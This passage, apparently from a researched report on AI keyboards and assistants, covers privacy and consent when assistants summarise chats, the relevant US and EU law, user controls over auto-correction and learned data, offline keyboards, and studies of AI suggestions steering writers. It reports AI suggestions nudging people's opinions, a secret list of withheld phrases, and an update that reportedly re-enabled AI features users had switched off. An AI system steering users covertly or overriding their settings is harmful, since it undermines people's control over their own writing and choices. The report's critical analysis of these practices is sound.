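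People often can't find out whether an assistant has read their messages, either. WhatsApp presents it as a benefit that nobody else in the chat can see when someone has summarised unread messages. This protects the person who asked for the summary, who may not want friends to know they skipped 80 messages, but it also removes the friends' chance to object. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* raises the same problem about a ChatGPT plug-in for Apple's messages. Its users give the chatbot access to their conversations, and their contacts may never know. The foundation suggests waiting for Siri AI to offer the feature, because Apple's sealed servers would keep even Apple from seeing the requests. That would better protect the contacts' messages, but the contacts still wouldn't know an assistant had read them.

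One argument for these features is that sending a message has always meant trusting the recipient, who can forward it, read it aloud or show it to a spouse. Another is that some people depend on software to read their messages. It would be absurd if a blind person needed every friend's permission to use a screen reader, or an immigrant needed permission to translate a message from the landlord. But summarising differs from forwarding, because someone who forwards a message has usually read it and decided that it was all right to share, while someone who taps "summarise" on 80 unread messages can't know whether one contains a friend's diagnosis.

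Whether other people in the chat would mind probably depends on what the service does with their messages. Few people would object to a phone that summarises their message locally and keeps nothing, but many more would object if a server stored it and trained on it. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets members of a chat prevent others from using its messages in AI features, but WhatsApp can't control what a phone's own assistant does.

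### Whose permission the law requires

American federal wiretap law generally allows someone to intercept a conversation if one party agrees. Someone who asks an assistant to summarize a chat is a party to it, so federal law offers the other participants little protection. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, from 1967, requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation and lets people sue for $5,000 per violation, so suits over AI features tend to rely on it.

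The leading precedent on the other party's consent predates these features. People who had never had a Gmail account sued Google because it scanned their emails to Gmail users and used the results to target advertising. In 2013 a federal judge in California, Lucy Koh, let most of the case proceed and rejected Google's argument that anyone who emails a Gmail user has agreed to the scanning. In 2014 she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because a court would have had to decide separately what each of them had agreed to.

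*Thele v. Google*, filed in November 2025, accused the company of turning on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet without asking users, in breach of the California law. Responding to similar reports that month, Google said it hadn't changed anyone's settings and doesn't train Gemini on Gmail messages. *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, is closer to the case of Uncle Dieter. Otter's AI notetaker joins online meetings. The plaintiff, who had no Otter account, alleged that it had recorded a conversation they took part in and that Otter used such recordings for training.

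Sealed servers could matter a great deal in such cases. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned companies such as Verizon sued because Google's AI had listened in on their calls to assist the call centre. In February 2025 the judge let the suit go ahead because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. Under that test, a company has a good defence if it can't read the messages, but a poor one if it only promises not to use them. The defence would depend on the kind of evidence that Apple gives researchers and that Google, at launch, had only planned to give. Some other California judges ask whether the company actually used the data, and under that test an ordinary server with a strict policy might be enough.

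To keep communications confidential, the EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to forbid others from intercepting or storing them without the consent of "the users concerned". It has covered apps such as WhatsApp since December 2020. The plural "users" suggests that one person's consent, given by tapping "summarise", isn't enough. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities commented on a draft law to replace the directive. They wanted companies to get everyone's consent before analysing the content of messages, with an exception for services that one user requests for purely personal purposes, such as translation or a virtual assistant, as long as this didn't harm other people's rights. The European Commission abandoned the draft in 2025, so the exception never became law.

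The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone can summarise a family chat without breaking the law. This exemption doesn't cover an employee who summarises a chat with clients, or the company that runs the assistant. The company needs a legal basis for handling messages from people who never signed up for the assistant. Using a sealed server lowers the risk to those people, but the regulation still applies because it covers automated handling of personal data even if no human sees the data.

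## What controls do users have over correction and data, and do they work?

People can switch off auto-correction and predictive text, stop a keyboard from changing particular words, and undo the changes they notice. These controls work well against wrong replacements, but they do less about suggestions that steer what someone writes and very little about phrases a keyboard never offers. Most controls over data make the keyboard somewhat less accurate or convenient. The companies don't appear to publish figures on how many people find or use any of these settings.

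The table sets the main controls against the three kinds of override.

| Control | Wrong replacement | Steering | Withheld phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the feature off | Prevents it, but also prevents right ones | Prevents it | No help |
| Personal dictionary or text shortcut | Prevents it for the words listed | No help | A shortcut can probably insert the phrase |
| Suggesting a word instead of replacing it | Leaves the choice to the writer | Can increase it | No help |
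| Underlining and undo | Reverses it if the writer notices | No help | No help |
| Showing how closely a text matches the AI's | No help | Reveals some of it | No help |

### Settings people choose before typing

On the iPhone, auto-correction, the suggestion bar and the grey completions inside the line each have their own switch, so turning off auto-correction doesn't turn off the suggestions. *Autokorekce na iPhonu zlobí* (2026), a guide from Letem světem Applem, a Czech news site about Apple products, calls this a common source of confusion. In TechRadar's *My iPhone keyboard was becoming infuriating for typing AI prompts*, a journalist whose messages were full of typos blamed predictive text for most of them and found that auto-correction could stay on with predictive text off.

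With auto-correction off, the iPhone underlines suspected misspellings in red and leaves them as typed, according to MacRumors' *How to Use and Disable Autocorrect on iPhone*. Office 95 treated suspected misspellings the same way.

Turning auto-correction off usually loses more time than it saves, though. Based on the counts and timings from the 2020 copying experiment, typists without it would have spent roughly 3,100 seconds fixing their own slips to save 480 seconds on wrong corrections. Switching it off saves time only if more than a third of its corrections are wrong. That could easily be true for a Frisian speaker using a Dutch keyboard, but it wouldn't be for most people.

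Users add words to a personal dictionary one at a time. Google explains that on Gboard they type the word, tap the red line under it and choose "Add to dictionary". Auto-correction should then leave the word alone, according to Tom's Guide's *This hidden Android feature can turbocharge autocorrect*. The iPhone's nearest equivalent is a workaround. Letem světem Applem suggests saving the word under Text Replacement, which Apple designed for expanding abbreviations, and leaving the shortcut blank. Both methods suit a friend's surname that the keyboard keeps getting wrong, but few people will think to add a name until the keyboard has already changed it.

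Text Replacement could also get around Apple's gray list. A user can probably save "United Ireland", which the iPhone won't suggest, with a shortcut such as "uire", because the feature inserts whatever the user has stored. But people who don't know about the list have no reason to try this.

For someone typing in a smaller language, selecting that language prevents more errors than any dictionary, if the phone supports it. Mendes (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27 expand language support for several system features*, reported that Apple had added more than 30 languages and variants across the keyboard and several other features. Google advises people who have trouble with Gboard to keep to one or two active languages, which doesn't help someone whose family chat mixes three.

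### What the writer can do while typing

A keyboard can show its best guess in the suggestion bar and leave the typed word alone. Turning off auto-correction while keeping predictive text comes close to this. The writer then decides on every change but has to read the suggestions, which takes time and exposes them to more influence on what they write.

An iPhone user who keeps auto-correction on can still stop a change before it happens by tapping the word as typed in the suggestion bar. Popular Science recommends this to people who misspell words on purpose for a joke and find it too slow to restore them afterwards. The bar is part of predictive text, however, so someone who turns predictive text off to avoid being steered by its suggestions also loses this quick way to prevent a replacement.

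No keyboard seems to let users set the confidence level required for a correction. SlashGear's *How To Manage Your Autocorrect Settings On Android* found that most of Gboard's correction settings can only be turned on or off, and the iPhone's auto-correction is also either on or off. In the earlier example, the correction threshold determined whether "mam" became "man", and users of Microsoft's LookOut could set such thresholds in 1999. A setting with three positions, from "correct often" to "correct only when nearly certain", would help people who write many unusual names without taking correction away from them.

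Most people may not know which setting suits them, but a keyboard could adjust the threshold based on the corrections they undo. If someone restores their own spelling after one correction in three, the threshold is too low for that person, and the keyboard could raise it without prompting them.

### Undoing a change

On the iPhone and Gboard, a writer can tap a marked correction to get the original back. Gboard users can't turn off the marks separately from auto-correction, Android Authority found. In SwiftKey, the backspace key restores the original word unless the user turns this feature off. The feature didn't work on the iPhone, according to an older version of Microsoft's instructions. Samsung Keyboard has two- and three-finger gestures for undo and redo, but users get them through a separate Samsung app, Good Lock, according to *5 Android keyboard apps you should use instead of Gboard*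 (Shah, 2026).

These tools depend on the writer noticing the change. Typists in the 2020 experiment left 36% of the wrong corrections in their text, and a mark under the word is meant to reduce that share. Researchers don't seem to have published a test of whether Apple's underline does this. A simple test would be to repeat the copying experiment with the underline on for only half the participants.

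The marks also fade, so a writer who rereads a long message before sending it may not notice a plausible wrong word. Just before the writer sends a message, a keyboard could list every word it changed, but none of the four companies' keyboards seems to do this. Listing fixes to typos like "teh" would be tiresome, so the keyboard could list only the cases where it replaced one valid word with another, which readers are most likely to misunderstand.

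Undo is more useful if the keyboard learns from it, because wrong corrections tend to repeat. Gboard users in smaller languages already teach the keyboard by reversing its changes. Dictation may gain a similar ability. Rao (2026), in *Gboard beta hints at a smarter Rambler that learns your words*, found signs in a November test version that Rambler, Gboard's AI voice mode, would remember words the user had corrected, recognise contacts' names and let people import their own words. Google had not released these features and might drop them.

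Getting a keyboard to forget a word is clumsier. Gboard users can remove an unwanted suggestion by holding it down and dragging it to the trash. For a wrongly learned word on the iPhone, Letem světem Applem recommends resetting the whole keyboard dictionary. With that fix, the student who couldn't get rid of "wyeth" would have lost every other word the phone had learned.

Gboard gives the writer more control over larger changes. Its proofreader changes the text only after the writer taps "Fix it", and the writer can undo the result to restore the original text. Google's *About proofread with Gboard* also describes a switch that removes the button. But if reading the software's version has changed how the writer sees the subject, undoing the rewrite doesn't reverse that.

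### Controls over data

Deleting what a keyboard has learned protects against someone who gets hold of the phone, or against an embarrassing suggestion appearing while a friend is watching. Gboard's "Delete learned words" clears it all at once, after the user types in a number to prevent accidental deletion. Deletion doesn't change a shared model that has already trained on the person's typing. For that model, the protection is differential privacy, which limits what it can reveal.

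Deleting the personal model also makes typing less accurate. Google's simulation of typists suggests that it would add about one wrong word in every 90 until the keyboard had learned again. A private typing mode is less disruptive. HeliBoard, an Android keyboard, has an incognito mode, and Gboard and SwiftKey have similar ones. Someone can use this mode to write about an illness without the keyboard learning the words, then return to normal typing. The mode affects only the keyboard's memory. The app that receives the message still has the text, as does any assistant that reads the screen.

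Gboard users can also opt out of training. This choice matters more than it used to, because phones in Google's 2026 system upload encrypted text, while phones in the old system sent only changes to a model. A user who opts out loses almost nothing, since they still receive the model that other people's typing has improved. But if most users of a small language opted out, the model for that language would get worse, or its privacy budget would have to rise.

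The other companies tie privacy more closely to features. SwiftKey users can keep their words from Microsoft by not signing in or by leaving backup off, but they then have to start again on a new phone. Samsung says it collects typed words when predictive text is on, so the clearest way to refuse is to turn it off and lose the suggestions. iPhone owners can deny Full Access to another company's keyboard, and the phone enforces that choice.

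A record of which suggestions people accept can be valuable to a company even if the words they type stay private. *Predictive Text Biases Writers*, a set of lecture slides by Arnold, describes a simulation based on a log of people reviewing a Chipotle restaurant while software offered them deliberately varied suggestions. Arnold used the record of accepted suggestions to work out a way of offering more of the kinds people accepted. A company could use the same method to find suggestions that serve its own purposes and that people will still accept. Google says that Gboard's usage statistics show which features people use most, but doesn't mention whether they include accepted suggestions.

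### What an offline keyboard gives up

Some Android keyboards never contact a server. HeliBoard is free, its code is public, and it has auto-correction, swipe typing and a clipboard history. FUTO Keyboard adds dictation that runs on the phone. Anyone can inspect its code, although its licence isn't fully open-source. In *Why I stopped using Google Keyboard and went all-in on FUTO Keyboard*, Shah (2026) calls FUTO Keyboard the closest in feel to Gboard.

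Users give up automatic syncing, so they have to export their dictionary by hand when they change phones. They also lose AI tools that proofread or rephrase, and FUTO has no stickers or GIFs. HeliBoard isn't in Google's app store, which will put off people who have never installed an app any other way.

Shah found little to complain about in FUTO's auto-correction, but that is one reviewer's impression, and there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of its accuracy with Gboard's. Working offline shouldn't reduce accuracy by itself, because Gboard's decoder also runs on the phone. A lack of training text is more likely to reduce it. Microsoft's engineers found that models trained only on general text performed poorly for typing, and the maker of an offline keyboard has no private messages to train on.

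A personal model could close much of that gap, since SwiftKey's longest-term users gained nothing from a newer shared model. If an offline keyboard learns on the phone in the same way, its users may notice the gap mostly in the first few months.

FUTO blocks offensive words by default and, unlike Apple, also lets users block any other word they don't want it to suggest. Withholding those words follows the user's choice rather than overriding it. FUTO's code is public, which also makes a secret list like Apple's much harder to keep.

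### Do people find the settings?

Some controls are hard to find, even for a technology journalist. In *Get rid of Siri AI’s aggressive writing controls in Mail*, Moren (2026) describes drafting a three-sentence reply in the Mac's Mail app when Apple's AI writing help began appearing. Moren searched Mail for an off switch and found none. Someone on Mastodon then explained that the switch is in Screen Time, which Apple designed mainly for parents. Users have to turn on "Content & Privacy" there before they can turn off "Writing Assistance".

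The security researcher Dormann (2026) reported the same arrangement on the iPhone, saying that iOS 27 has no single switch for Apple's AI features and that installing it turned them back on for people who had switched them off. This is one person's account, posted the day after the release, but if it is right, the update overrode a choice those users had already made.

Official help can lag behind the software too. Google's instructions direct people to a menu called "Text correction", but on the phone Wate (2026) describes in *6 Gboard settings I change the moment I get a new Android*, the menu was called "Corrections and suggestions". Wate also objects that Gboard has some of its best options off by default and some annoying ones on, though a default can't please everyone. Wate turns off automatic capital letters, for example, while accepting that most people like them.

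These are anecdotes, and there is little better evidence. Nine in ten students in the 2022 frustration experiment kept auto-correction on, but they may have liked it or just had no reason to open the settings. A phone maker could test this by selling phones with auto-correction on to a random half of buyers and off to the other half. If most people in both groups left the setting alone, the default would be determining whether they used auto-correction. Arnold urges the companies to publish how often people accept suggestions and the results of their own tests of the effect on writing.

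In August 2026 Android Authority asked its readers whether they trusted Gboard with everything they typed. Of 268 votes, 51% were for "Not really, but I use it anyway", 20% for trusting it, 16% for having already switched and 13% for never having thought about it. The poll appeared in Shah's article about leaving Gboard and readers chose whether to vote, so the results can't be generalized to all phone users. They do illustrate that someone can dislike a keyboard's data practices and keep using it. In another poll of the site's readers, with 711 votes, 63% said they would move to Microsoft's or Samsung's keyboard if Gboard disappeared, and 26% chose HeliBoard or FUTO.

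### Showing writers what the AI contributed

A switch can stop suggestions from steering writers only by removing them, and warning people that their assistant was biased didn't protect them from its influence. Some researchers have tried to make the influence visible instead. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), from Simon Fraser University in Canada, measured how much an AI's text shaped people's own writing, then presented an editor that shows how closely their text resembles the AI's.

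The researchers recruited 54 people online and excluded seven who had used outside tools. The remaining 47 read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years", in which a man, Bob, waits to meet an old friend, Jimmy, who has become a policeman. Each person did one task with AI help and one without. In the first task, they judged whether Bob had been wise to wait, and those with AI help received a finished paragraph. In the second, they rewrote the ending from Jimmy's point of view, and those with AI help received a five-point outline.

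Anyone writing about the same story will use some of the same words as the AI. The researchers therefore also compared the AI's text with writing by people who hadn't seen it, to check whether those who had seen it matched it more closely. They used four measures, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

| Resemblance to the AI's text | Judging Bob, no AI | Judging Bob, with AI | New ending, no AI | New ending, with AI |
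|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Words and their grammatical roles | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Positive or negative tone | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

When the AI supplied a finished paragraph, three of the four measures rose significantly, and tone matched about twice as often. When it supplied an outline, only tone matching rose significantly. This might mean that an outline leaves writers freer than a finished answer, and the paper suggests that changing the form of the help may do more good than adding warnings. But the two kinds of help came with different tasks, which could also explain the gap. The researchers call their tests exploratory, and with so many measures and so few people, one or two of the smaller differences could be chance.

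Most people knew they had used the AI. Of the 47, 37 said so, and 28 thought they would have written something different without it. More of the users said it had given them direction (22) than said it had affected their wording (10). People with AI help took three to five minutes longer on average, although that difference wasn't significant.

The researchers then built an editor in which a writer pastes any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the draft show how closely the draft matches that text on measures like those in the study. They tested it with only four students, who wrote three paragraphs on a subject of their choice and talked through what they were doing. One tried to push the bars down, another saw a bar jump after pasting in some text, and a third decided there was room to "rely more" on the AI. Nobody wrote without the bars for comparison, and the researchers say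 they can't make strong claims about the editor's effect.

A writer can also lower the bars' scores by paraphrasing the AI's text while keeping its argument, a weakness that a larger trial wouldn't remove. Most of the people who used the AI in the main study said it had given them direction, and meaning was the one measure that didn't rise significantly in either task. A low score could therefore reassure a writer whose opinion the assistant had changed. Writers who want to check whether their opinion has changed would do better to write down their view first and compare it with the finished text.

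### Questions and competing suggestions

Other designs try to reduce the steering itself. Arnold tested prompts that ask a question and leave the answer to the writer. Thirty people recruited online each named a film, a book and a travel destination they knew well, and wrote encyclopedia-style sentences about them. Some prompts were extracts from good Wikipedia articles on other subjects. For a science-fiction film, one extract described how "Blade Runner" had divided critics. Other prompts turned the same extracts into questions, such as "How did critics react?" Asked which prompts they would most like to have, which made writing easiest and which were easiest to understand, 24 or 25 of the 30 chose the questions each time.

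The result is only about preference. People who answer questions seem likely to write more varied or more independent text, since a question contains no wording to copy, but the study doesn't show this. A question can also influence what people write. "What harm does social media do?" sets the topic, and in the experiments on opinions the choice of topic seems to have been much of the influence, though the writer still has to supply the reasons. Everyone in Arnold's study got the same prompts, because it tested only how to present them. A current language model could probably write questions to suit each draft.

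Showing several different suggestions spreads the influence across more words. In the invented baseball example, a keyboard that offers only "man" raises the chance that two captions match from 30% to 36%. If it offers "man", "player" and "batter", and one writer in five picks among them at random, the chance stays at about 30%. But the share of captions using "hitter" still falls from 10% to 8%, because the keyboard never suggests it. This fits the caption experiment, in which people wrote fewer unusual words even though the keyboard always showed three suggestions.

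For whole sentences, the alternatives would have to differ in what they argue. Three completions that all favour the death penalty offer only a choice of phrasing. An assistant could offer one argument on each side, which would make a one-sided bias much easier to spot, but writers would have more to read and might not like that. Earlier research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* found that interfaces designed to make people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced overreliance, but people often liked using them less.

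The simplest remedy on a phone is to delay suggestions. Arnold proposes that a keyboard suggest a word only after the writer has typed its first letter, so that the writer has to start each word unprompted. Swiping also requires the writer to have a word in mind, although Arnold notes that people may avoid words the software keeps misreading. On an iPhone, the gray list interferes most with swiping, so a writer who swipes to avoid being steered by suggestions is more likely to run into a phrase that Apple has blocked.
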